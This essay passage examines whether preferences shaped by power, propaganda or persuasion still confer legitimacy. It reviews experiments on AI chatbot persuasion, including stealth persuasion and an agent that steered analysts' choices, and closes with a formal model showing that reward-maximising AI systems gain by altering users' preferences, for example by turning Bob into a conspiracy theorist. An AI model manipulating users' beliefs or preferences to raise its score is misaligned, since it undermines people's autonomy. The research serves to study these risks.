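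But he sees that this could condemn too much. A belief isn't false because a powerful person caused it, and good teachers have power over pupils who never chose to be in the classroom. Williams therefore proposes a test: would people give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it? If they could use only their present beliefs to answer, almost anything would pass. If they had to adopt an outsider's beliefs, the test would do little more than repeat the outsider's criticism. Williams instead imagines them starting from their own beliefs and gradually questioning them:

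1. They believe that the distribution of power is just.
2. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group trained them to.
3. They see that these instructors get their authority from the system, and so are in a position to vouch for it only if it is just.
4. They notice that the instructors would have believed in their own authority anyway, since the system benefits them and they had the same training.

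By the end, they have no reason to believe what the instructors told them about justice. The argument resembles Schechter's account of debunking, but Williams adds a circularity in which the system's defenders depend on it for their authority.

The same reasoning doesn't discredit geography lessons. Teachers have no obvious motive to lie about rivers, and students can use what they learn to find other ways to check where the rivers are. A resident of the incinerator town who learned from the party's textbooks that only the party can govern competently may have no other way to check that claim.

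Williams concludes that the disadvantaged would regard the system as unjust, not merely open to doubt. This is a large step, because a bad argument for a system doesn't prove that the system is bad. He reasons that the disadvantaged already know that others have power over them, and that without a justification, this is one group coercing another for its own benefit. The step works if the powerful must justify themselves, as the Basic Legitimation Demand implies. But the party might still have a good justification unrelated to what it taught the residents. The test would then discredit the residents' acceptance without settling whether the party should govern.

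### Acceptance without domination

Ugur Aytac (2021) argues in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* that Williams's principle detects faulty reasoning, which isn't always a sign of domination. This matters because Williams uses the principle to find subtle forms of coercion and so distinguish political rule from domination.

Aytac imagines a ruler who discriminates against a group of outsiders. The insiders come to share a social identity with the ruler, partly because of how he treats the outsiders. They accept his claim to rule only because they feel that he is one of them. Aytac draws on research in social psychology, which has found that dividing people into groups, even on trivial grounds, can make them favour their own. The insiders' acceptance fails Williams's test because the ruler's power produced it, even though he hasn't coerced them.

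Aytac compares the insiders to someone who hears that the police have arrested a violent man. She feels safer, starts going out at night and becomes careless about other dangers. The police's use of force has influenced her and even made her less rational, but they have not coerced her. A critic could say that the ruler deprived the insiders of the ability to judge him fairly. Aytac replies that the ruler may have the same bias, in which case he hasn't kept for himself an ability he took from them. It would be different if he had censored the news and knew what they didn't.

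He proposes a revised principle under which acceptance fails to count only if the power being justified is the sole cause of the acceptance and the ruler exercises that power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept it. Acceptance that is produced by compulsory indoctrination or depends on censorship still doesn't count, but the insiders' acceptance now does.

This revision works well for finding out whether the ruler dominates the insiders. It works less well if their acceptance is meant to show that he rules well, because a biased opinion is poor evidence even if nobody coerced the person who holds it. The revision would also allow a ruler to gain real support from sixty people by mistreating the other forty. Aytac accepts that such a state might be only partly legitimate, in relation to those who accept it. The forty would still have a complaint about how the ruler treats them,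 but not about how the majority formed its opinion.

### Civic education and the amount of influence

A just state also teaches children to support it. It makes them attend school, chooses much of the curriculum and benefits when they grow up to obey the law. Glen Newey (2019), in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loops*, objects that schools may also use coercion to teach Boyle's law, which doesn't make it wrong to accept Boyle's law. He thinks Williams's test can't separate civic education that undermines consent from civic education that doesn't.

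As Newey reads it, the test is whether people would still accept the regime without its coercive influence. We can imagine many ways a citizen might have grown up without the state's schools, and she supports the state in only some of them. Newey sees no neutral way to choose between them, and suspects that people will answer according to what they already think of the regime.

The test in *Truth and Truthfulness* avoids part of this objection because it leaves a citizen's education as it was and depends on what she would think if she understood it. That is still hypothetical, but we can come closer to an answer by telling her how the state chose her textbooks and seeing what she says. If she has watched governments lose elections and courts rule against ministers, she has reasons to support the constitution besides her teachers' word. If she has only their word, her support may fail the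 test even in a just state. Williams could accept this, since a state can deserve support from people who support it for bad reasons.

It remains unclear how much of people's acceptance must be produced by power before it stops counting. Williams sometimes writes of a "basic cause" of a belief and sometimes of the "sole reason" for it. Requiring power to be the sole reason is very lenient, because the support of a resident who backs the party mostly because of its radio station, but also likes the new bus shelter, would still count. If any contribution from power were enough to disqualify acceptance, no government that ran schools could have supporters who counted.

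We could ask whether a resident would still support the party if she set aside everything she believes only on its authority. This test is more sensible than measuring how much each cause contributed to her support, but it can give odd results. Suppose the party's radio station and an independent church both taught her loyalty, and either would have been enough. Her support would pass the test because it would survive without the radio station, even though the party did all it could to produce it.

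Williams treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so he doesn't need an exact cutoff. A government could be less legitimate the more of its support came from its own power. An election is less flexible, because somebody has to take office.

### Opposition and rival sources

It may be easier to check whether people could have reached another view than to trace how they reached the one they have. An obvious proposal is that a majority helps to make a government legitimate only if opposition parties can organise, criticise the government and realistically win, and people can get information from sources the government doesn't control. Williams says the first reason liberals value free speech is that people need to know whether the state is meeting the Basic Legitimation Demand.

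By Jürgen Habermas's more ambitious standard, a belief is sound if people could have accepted it in a discussion free from illegitimate power. Williams objects that we can't say in general, before the discussion, which kinds of power are illegitimate. Even a good argument has power over people. Free opposition is a more modest condition, and an observer can at least check some facts about it, such as whether the party has closed a newspaper.

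But rival sources don't guarantee a well-informed public. Williams distinguishes an idealised market of ideas, in which evidence and argument determine what succeeds, from the commercial market in news and entertainment, where messages compete for attention and often get it for reasons that have nothing to do with truth. Science comes closer to the ideal partly because it isn't open to everyone. Scientists need long training, and journals reject most cranks without a hearing.

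Managing public debate more closely might help. The American philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn took as his model a town meeting, in which a chairman keeps order so that everything worth saying gets said. Williams reports the objection that people often engage in political speech to change the agenda, and that a chairman who excludes disorderly speech may exclude these attempts too. If the ruling party appoints the chairman, it again has power over the opinions that are supposed to justify its power. Free opposition therefore seems necessary in most cases, but it can't be sufficient, because Gary had free speech and hardly anyone there mentioned the smoke.

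### Leaders who create the opinions they represent

Some theorists of representation think all this rests on the mistaken assumption that people have preferences before politics begins and leaders then either follow or distort them. Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2010), describes representation as a claim that politicians and others make to speak for a group, which the group may accept or reject. Lisa Disch's *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) argues that leaders help to form both the group and its preferences. For example, commuters, shopkeepers and parents may not think of themselves as having a common interest in clean air until someone campaigns on their behalf.

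If Disch is right, a leader's influence on a preference can't count against it. She proposes judging representation by how far it encourages objections from the people represented, including those who haven't yet spoken. Schumpeter also thought politics produces the popular will, but he gave voters little to do between elections, while Disch expects them to challenge their representatives.

Her view conflicts less with Williams's principle than it first appears. The principle applies to coercive power that produces its own acceptance, so it would count against the party that runs the schools. It would not count against an opposition candidate who creates a majority for clean air, because she shapes people's preferences without using state power. Constructivists are right that we can't compare every preference with one that leaders never touched, but they haven't shown that the kind of power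 a leader uses makes no difference.

Contestation is also a limited test, because the people least able to object may be those the party has influenced most. If nobody objects, we again have to decide what the silence means. Disch's standard is most useful when people have objected, because we can then see whether anyone with power had to respond.

In *How Propaganda Works* (2015), Jason Stanley is especially concerned with propaganda that appeals to an ideal while helping to undermine it. For example, a government that closes opposition newspapers to "protect honest debate" might win support from people who value honest debate. The speaker may be sincere and every statement true. Stanley thinks people miss the conflict between the ideal and the policy because they hold flawed ideological beliefs, such as that the newspapers' readers are too ignorant to take part in a real debate. He argues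 that large inequalities encourage such beliefs, because people who benefit from inequality want to think they deserve their advantages.

Propaganda of this kind can turn people against the opposition that was supposed to make their consent meaningful. It is also hard to identify without taking sides. A government that closes a newspaper might be silencing critics or stopping a foreign intelligence service, and its supporters and opponents will disagree about which.

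### What to do with the sixty votes

Suppose an election commission decided that 25 of the ruling party's 60 supporters owed their opinions to its schools and radio station, and excluded their votes. The party would lose by 35 to 40, and the commission would have chosen the government. Lukes used his idea of real interests to explain why people don't complain, not to justify discounting their votes. In practice the ruling party would probably appoint the commission, which would then attribute the opposition's votes to foreign propaganda. Its claim to be protecting voters from manipulation would itself be the kind of propaganda Stanley describes.

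Williams's principle suggests counting all sixty votes but denying that they justify the party's rule. Williams says that losing a political decision doesn't mean the losing side was wrong. The sixty votes can therefore determine who holds office, unless fraud gives a court grounds to annul the election. But the party still owes the other forty residents a justification, and it can't provide one by citing a majority that it trained. Williams accepts that judgements about legitimacy can have practical consequences, including for how other states deal with a government.

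In *From politics to democracy?* (2023), Prinz and Scerri argue that Williams doesn't distinguish clearly enough between legitimacy and democracy. They think democracy requires ordinary people to have enough organised power to check elites. A party could offer every resident a justification and still leave them unable to do anything if they rejected it. On this view, the forty need organised power, and a better explanation of why they lost would not be enough.

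Herman and Chomsky, Disch and Stanley would all put more effort into changing the conditions under which people form opinions. The town could sell the radio station, let teachers choose their own textbooks and stop the party from handing out jobs. These reforms would protect the next vote without requiring anyone to decide which residents were indoctrinated in the last one. But the reforms would need support from residents who formed their opinions under the old conditions and may see nothing wrong with those conditions.

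Williams thinks criticism of a closed society often begins with outside influence. As information spreads and people stop believing the official story, rulers may need to coerce them more openly to stay in power, which gives people further reason to doubt the story. If a newspaper from the next town started reporting on the party and the party banned it, some of the sixty might ask for the first time why they had trusted the radio.

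## How far do propaganda and persuasion change what people want?

Counting broadcasts won't show whether the ruling party's schools and radio station produced its sixty votes. Researchers need a comparison group, such as similar people who heard less propaganda or people randomly assigned to hear less of it.

It also matters whether propaganda changes Marta's belief about her chance of a pay rise, her attitude to the tariff, or a basic value, such as how much she cares about national self-sufficiency for its own sake. An attitude here is how far someone favours or opposes a policy, party or group. Because a new belief can change an attitude, a study that finds a shift in support for a policy usually doesn't show whether anyone's basic values changed.

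### States that control radio and schools

German radio is an unusually good test of propaganda because its political content switched from anti-Nazi to pro-Nazi. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared places with stronger and weaker radio signals. Between 1929 and 1932, when political news on the radio was hostile to the Nazis, access to radio reduced their vote. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the radio, and by the election five weeks later the effect had reversed. Radio later helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews.

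Nazi broadcasts were most effective in places where antisemitism had historically been strong, and they reduced support for the Nazi message in places where antisemitism had been weak. But the study measured behaviour, and some people who voted for the Nazis or denounced a neighbour in 1933 may have been frightened or opportunistic rather than persuaded.

*Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany* (2015), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 of about 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. People who had grown up under the Nazis were much more antisemitic than people born earlier or later, and the difference was greatest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. The regime had ended decades before the surveys, so fear of it can't explain the answers. The study is strong evidence that the effects of indoctrination can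 last a lifetime, even when a later state teaches the opposite. It is weaker evidence about school lessons in particular, because those children were also exposed to the Hitler Youth, the radio and the war.

A Chinese reform introduced new school textbooks in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students only a year apart in age could have studied different politics courses. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had used the new books had more favourable views of how China is governed, a different idea of democracy and more doubts about free markets, largely as the government had intended, according to its documents. Evidence on their behaviour was mixed. Students at an elite university are also very good at remembering what they were taught to write, so some may have repeated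 it instead of giving their own views, although they were answering a survey and not an exam.

Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of bypassing censorship in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave some of about 1,800 university students in Beijing free software to get past the state's internet controls, and followed the students for 18 months. Access alone had almost no effect. Around half the students never used the software, and those who did rarely read foreign news. But when the researchers also encouraged students for a few months to visit foreign news sites, many kept reading afterwards. They learned facts the state had censored, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the economy.

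Their earlier trust therefore depended partly on not having read certain things, which is roughly the condition in Colburn's test for covert influence. The first result is just as important for anyone who hopes that a free press will undo propaganda. Most students weren't looking for foreign articles, so the state didn't have to block all of them.

### Campaigns that face opponents

Election campaigns in democracies are far less successful. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Campaigns in these experiments randomly chose which voters would get a visit, a call, a letter or an advertisement. The best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact months before the election made some difference,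 but the effect faded before people voted. Contact also worked in a few contests where a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to find voters who might care.

Newer experiments have also mostly found small effects. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck (2020) showed 49 political advertisements to about 34,000 people in 59 experiments. On average, an advertisement changed voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, even though the researchers asked people soon after they had watched it. Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users for the six weeks before the 2020 American election. With more than 60,000 users in the study, they detected no effect on knowledge, turnout or opinions of the candidates.

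As with commercial advertising, years of persuasion could have a large effect even if a little more of it has a small one. Still, these studies make it hard to argue that one more leaflet explains why someone votes as she does.

### Conversations with AI systems

AI chatbots could change how much persuasion affects voters because they can hold a separate conversation with each one. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. They recruited 2,306 people in the United States, 1,530 in Canada and 2,118 in Poland.

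A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. That is about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Changes in voting intentions are easier to interpret, because a person who moves from 10 to 14 on that scale will still vote for Trump. One of the senior researchers told AFP that about one in 25 Americans switched, as did roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles (Vanguard, *AI chatbots can influence voters*, 2025). About a third of the American effect remained after a month.

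In the largest experiments, which are British, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much people agreed with policy statements after talking to a model for two to ten turns. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that the average shift was about 10 points out of 100, across 19 models and more than 42,000 people. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference, but filling them with facts made them much more persuasive.

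Hackenburg and a larger group then matched AI models against champion debaters and professional canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The AI models moved people's views about 5 points further than the human experts did, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), and got people to give more real money to charity.

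Whether the evidence is accurate matters for discounting. If a model persuades someone with accurate evidence that she can check, she is in much the same position as the resident whom the engineer persuaded. But false evidence can persuade people too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted the misleading models more. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the harm. An aggregator therefore can't tell from the size of a shift, say 10 points, whether it came from good evidence or from lies.

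People can be influenced without being given an argument. In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) asked 2,582 people to write about issues such as the death penalty, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. Both experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plan before collecting data so they couldn't choose an analysis to suit the results. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant had shifted towards the side it favoured, and by more than those of people who had read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Neither warning participants about the bias beforehand nor telling them afterwards reduced the effect.

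Warnings work better in conversations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,500 people in Britain talked to a chatbot set up to persuade them. Labeling it as AI made no meaningful difference, but telling people that its purpose was to persuade them reduced its effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also found that a general warning before the conversation helped. Perhaps people can argue back once they know a chatbot's purpose, but find it harder to resist a suggestion that has become part of their own sentence.

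### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

These experiments paid people for their attention. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) instead tested a chatbot that had to wait for an economic policy to come up naturally in conversation. This preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used this custom chatbot, which argued against each person's existing view of the policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was doing so. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

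Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread), and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If attitudes follow a bell curve, someone who started in the middle would move past about 1% of other people with the stealth chatbot and about 14% with the open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effect was 1 percentage point for the stealth chatbot and 21 for the open conversation.

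The open conversation confirms the earlier experiments, but the stealth result shows that chatbots may persuade people very little in ordinary use. The most likely reason is that ordinary users encounter fewer persuasive messages. Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments with paid participants guarantee that people receive the message. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may hardly ever give it a reason to mention economic policy, and Kalla points out that chatbots cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

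Campaigns have the same difficulty. One American firm sent more than 3 million AI-written texts during the 2026 midterm campaign, which led to just over 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is about 12 per 1,000 texts. Even if one conversation in ten changed a vote, as in Canada and Poland, the campaign would gain roughly one vote per 1,000 texts.

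Secrecy probably also weakens the argument, because a chatbot that has to seem neutral can't argue openly for one side. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) offers some support for this from a study of shopping. About 61% of people chose a sponsored product when a model openly tried to sell it, but only 40.7% did when the model was instructed to hide its intent. Time may matter too, since people in the stealth arm had eight weeks of news and conversation to offset whatever the chatbot told them, while the open conversation came at the end.

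Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since most people in the writing experiments didn't notice the bias and their attitudes still moved. But those participants had to write about the death penalty while using the assistant. The size of the effect seems to depend more on whether people are made to pay attention to a subject than on whether they know about the influence. That would also help explain why schools are so effective, since a government can make a child study politics for years and keep other books out of the classroom.

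Kalla's result is limited to one policy on which people already had a view, and eight weeks is short compared with a childhood. The stealth chatbot also differed from the open conversation in exposure, tone and timing, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Election results are poor evidence of whether propaganda changes what people want. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that close to 300 AI-generated advertisements, mostly sponsored by Republicans and backed by more than $187 million, ran before the 2026 midterms. The Democrats won easily, but they might have won by more without the advertisements.

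### Beliefs, attitudes and values

The studies measured different things, and few came close to measuring basic values.

| Study | What it measured |
|---|---|
| Adena and colleagues | Behaviour: votes, party membership, denunciations |
| Voigtländer and Voth | Beliefs about Jews and attitudes towards them, decades later |
| Cantoni and colleagues | Political attitudes, some behaviour |
| Chen and Yang | Knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and intended behaviour |
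| Kalla and Broockman | Choice of candidate |
| Lin and colleagues | Attitudes to candidates, voting intentions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Attitudes to policies |
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes to social issues |
| Kalla | Attitude to one economic policy |

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) makes the most direct claim about values. It found that short chats changed people's ratings of how immoral something was, and that the changes lasted. Participants rated the persuasive chatbot and a neutral one as about equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. But a person can come to rate tax evasion as less immoral because she has learned that it does less harm than she supposed, even though she cares about harm as much as before.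 To show that a basic value had changed, researchers would need evidence that people now weigh the same agreed facts differently, across many issues.

Persuasion can also change how confident people are in their views. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less sure of their political views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that a model could make them surer. Ballots don't record how sure voters are, so an aggregator could miss this effect entirely unless the less confident voters stayed home.

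An official who wanted to discount only implanted values would find little evidence here to rely on. The best evidence that persuasion can implant values comes from people who grew up under the Nazis, and it concerns the effect of a whole childhood under a dictatorship. Most of the other effects could be changes in what people believe about a candidate or a policy rather than in what they value.

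### Whose preference did the campaign produce?

Suppose a well-run experiment establishes that 50% of residents would support the incinerator without the company's campaign, and that 55% would support it with the campaign. The 5-point difference is the share of residents the campaign won over minus the share it put off, so the campaign may have changed many more than five minds in every hundred.

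Take 100 residents who saw the campaign. Each belongs to one of four groups:

- *a* residents support the plant either way.
- *b* residents support it only because of the campaign.
- *c* residents would have supported it, but the campaign put them off.
- *d* residents oppose it either way.

The experiment gives us two totals, and the bounds follow from them.

1. Without the campaign, supporters are the people in groups *a* and *c*, so *a* + *c* = 50.
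2. With it, supporters are the people in groups *a* and *b*, so *a* + *b* = 55.
3. Subtracting one from the other gives *b* = *c* + 5.
4. Since *c* can't be less than 0, *b* is at least 5. At least 5 of the 55 supporters, or 9%, owe their view to the campaign.
5. Everyone in group *b* would otherwise have been an opponent, and there would have been only 50 opponents. So *b* is at most 50, which is 91% of the 55.

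| Group | Fewest won over | Most won over |
|---|---|---|
| Support either way (*a*) | 50 | 5 |
| Won over (*b*) | 5 | 50 |
| Put off (*c*) | 0 | 45 |
| Oppose either way (*d*) | 45 | 0 |

The experiment would give the same result under either column. A larger sample would make the figures of 50% and 55% more precise but wouldn't narrow the range between 9% and 91%, because nobody can be observed both with and without seeing the campaign. Jin Tian and Judea Pearl proved general bounds of this kind in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000). The range gets wider as the effect gets smaller. If support rose only from 50% to 51%, the share could be anything from 2% to 98%, so an average effect near zero doesn't prove that a campaign had no effect on individuals.

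The upper end is far-fetched here, since the campaign would have to put off 45 people out of 100. If it put off nobody, the answer would be exactly 9%. But that assumption is risky, because the same broadcasts on German radio gained support in some districts and lost it in others.

Knowing which groups react differently can narrow the range. Suppose half the residents live on the east side, where the campaign raised support from 40% to 60%. The other half live on the west side, where it cut support from 60% to 50%. Overall support still rises from 50% to 55%. But for every 100 residents on each side, the campaign must have won over at least 20 in the east, which is 18% of the 110 supporters in total. That is double the previous minimum, while the maximum is still 91%.

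Even if we knew exactly how many supporters owe their view to a campaign, we wouldn't know which ones. If the number is 5 out of 55, an official still has 55 identical ballots. Surveying people before and after the campaign wouldn't identify those 5 either, because some people who switched would have switched anyway, and the campaign may have kept others from switching.

People can't reliably identify the influence themselves, either. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI imperceptibly manipulates our decisions") reports an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had 50 professional analysts each evaluate a farming programme with help from an AI agent. The analysts faced four choices of method, each with two reasonable options, and a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time.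 Afterwards, 52% considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had the others.

Attribution becomes easier when the effect is large, as it was in the same experiment. Analysts who started with an opinion abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent opposed it, and in only 6% when the agent agreed. By the reasoning used for the incinerator, at least 54 of every 60 changes of mind under an opposing agent, or 90%, wouldn't have happened if the agent had agreed. These figures are rough because there were so few analysts, and the researchers had deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual. An official who found an effect that large could be fairly confident that most of the people who changed their minds did so because of the influence, but campaigns that face opponents hardly ever have effects near that size.

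## What goes wrong when a system counts preferences it helped to create?

Laws, markets and some AI systems both shape people's preferences and respond to them, so they may be responding partly to their own effects. A campaign, by contrast, tries to change a count that someone else makes.

Cass Sunstein made this argument about law in *Legal Interference with Private Preferences* (1986). He argued that laws shape people's preferences, in response to a familiar liberal view that the state should take those preferences as given and help people satisfy them. Suppose a city has built roads and no railways for fifty years. Its residents have bought houses with garages and learned to enjoy driving. Officials who say that residents want more roads are right, but earlier officials helped create that preference.

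The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets form tastes as well as serving them. This can happen without the advertising that much of Galbraith's argument relied on. Suppose neighbours used to mind each other's children for free, and then a company starts selling childcare by the hour. Some years later, people may feel awkward about asking a neighbour for a favour, and so buy more childcare. The rising sales would look like evidence that the company had met a demand that existed before it opened.

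### Preference architecture

The same problem affects a popular defence of nudges. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a government may steer people towards options that serve their own ends, as long as they remain free to choose otherwise. A canteen manager has to put something at the front of the counter, so she can't avoid influencing what people eat. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that she should put the salad first if that helps diners be as healthy as they already want to be.

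Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, objects that arranging people's choices also changes what they want. If every canteen puts salad first for years, tastes will probably shift, though a single lunch where burgers are hard to find won't change them. People enrolled in a pension by default may take the default as advice or as a sign of what most people do, or they may try the pension and like it. Kniess calls this "preference architecture" and thinks it is often as unavoidable as the design of the canteen counter.

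If a government may steer choices because it can't avoid influencing them, then by the same reasoning it may steer preferences, which Sunstein and Thaler say they don't want it to do. If the reasoning fails for preferences, it fails for choices too. The government also can't justify the steering by saying that it gives people what they want, because what they want depends partly on the steering.

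Kniess proposes that governments promote goods that any rational and reasonable person desires, and leave conflicts between those goods to free democratic debate. A government could then justify a policy without relying on preferences the policy will create. But the debate is less independent, because the citizens taking part grew up with the arrangements they are debating.

### Approval that either policy would have won

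Suppose 100 diners are evenly split over whether salad or burgers should come first. After the manager puts salad first for a year, 70 prefer salad first. If she had put burgers first, 70 would have come to prefer burgers first. Whichever she chooses, she can run an honest survey a year later and report 70% support.

The survey gives her a reason to leave the counter alone now, because most diners would dislike a change. But it isn't evidence that she chose better a year ago, because the other choice would have produced as much support. She is justifying her choice with support that the choice itself produced. This can happen without the coercive power that Williams's critical theory principle is about, and without anyone lying or bypassing anyone's reason.

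The manager would have a good argument for salad if 60 diners would have preferred salad first even after a year of burgers first. But she couldn't learn that from a survey of people who had spent the year with salad first.

The survey may help to create the answer. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, warns that the designers of a system for collecting people's values could use loaded phrases or leave out options (Baum 2024, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*). Even a fair question can have some effect. A resident who has never put a price on clean air has to work one out when a cost-benefit analyst asks. She may then stick to it, much as the Swedish voters moved towards answers they believed they had given. An analyst who asked her every year might see her answers become steadier and wrongly conclude that she had held the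 preference before the first question.

### A model of preferences that change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They started from the Markov decision process, a standard model of an AI system that acts in a series of steps. In the standard model, one fixed reward function scores every step, and the system's task is to get the highest expected total. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change, and let the system's actions change it. Their model has these parts:

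- *s* is the situation outside the person.
- θ is the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions as well as her preferences.
- *a* is an action the system can take.
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that the action will lead to a new situation *s′* and a new cognitive state θ′.
- *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

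A person in one state can also rate what happens while she is in another. When sober, she may have firm views about whether a friend should give her the car keys when she is drunk, and she may disagree once drunk.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it has the highest expected total score when θ is used to score every step. When some policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach, the designer can adopt it. Carroll and colleagues call all other cases "normatively ambiguous", and in these the designer has to decide which state's scores to use.

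### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or lets him recover. The original Bob scores each step of showing him the theories at −100 and each step of doing nothing at +10. The altered Bob scores them at +100 and −100. The original Bob wants the system never to show him the theories, even if he comes to like them, while the altered Bob wants it to show them at every step.

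Suppose the system influences Bob three times in a row. The first act affects Bob while he has his original preferences, and the other two affect him after his preferences have changed. The total depends on which preferences we use for scoring.

| Preferences used | Three acts of influence | Doing nothing three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 | +30 |
| Bob's initial ones | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 | +30 |
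| Bob's final ones | +100 + 100 + 100 = +300 | +30 |

The system does better on two of the three standards if it changes Bob. The final row is the most extreme because even the first act, which the original Bob hated, counts as a success there.

Most people will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues give the same numbers to a different story, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise. While she is tired, she doesn't want nudges. Once she has some energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her every time, even when she is tired. Many people would side with the later Diana here, though others would think the trainer should leave her in peace. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, a rule that uses only the scores and how they change can't favour both the original Bob and the later Diana. To treat the cases differently, we would need other information,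 such as whether false evidence led Bob to believe the theories.

A defender of the moment-by-moment total could say that the numbers are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is such a disaster, the original Bob should score the first act at −10,000, and then it would take a long time for the influence to raise the total. Carroll and colleagues answer that he would then be choosing his score to win. The altered Bob could raise his own score in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop. This objection is fair if the scores are only what each Bob reports. If there is a fact about how much each Bob cares, we could in principle use that instead, but we would have to compare the strength of feeling of two people who never exist at the same time.

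### Why longer periods reward influence

The case for influencing Bob gets stronger the longer the system has to benefit from it. Over *n* steps, using his preferences at each moment:

1. Constant influence scores −100 once and +100 on each of the other *n* − 1 steps, which comes to 100*n* − 200.
2. Doing nothing scores 10*n*.
3. Influence therefore scores higher when 90*n* is more than 200, which is true from the third step onwards.

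Over 100 steps, influencing Bob scores 9,800 points and doing nothing scores 1,000. Compared with doing nothing, influencing him loses 110 points on the first step and gains 90 on every later step. Given enough steps, a steady gain will exceed any initial loss.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases with two cognitive states, where a particular action changes the person permanently. Suppose a system maximises the total score over time, with each step scored by the preferences the person has at that moment. If the average score per step after the change can be higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough period every policy that maximises the total will change the person. The new preferences only have to be easier to satisfy, not better in any other respect. Nobody has to intend the change, because a training process that selects for high totals will tend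 to produce a system that makes it, if the system can learn how.

Shortening the planning period removes some of these incentives, since the system may not have time to change the person or benefit from the change, but it can create others. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a clickbait headline scores higher than real news today but leaves the reader disillusioned tomorrow. A system that considers only the next click will choose the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not. They report that YouTube explored longer planning periods partly for this reason.

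### Locking in the first preferences

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences gives influence −300, but this can solve the problem only if somebody records those preferences before he changes. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first measures his preferences, the initial preferences are the altered ones, and the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then stops being a conspiracy theorist by chance, the system will score higher by changing him back. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Measuring his preferences again every month may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will still ask for conspiracy theories.

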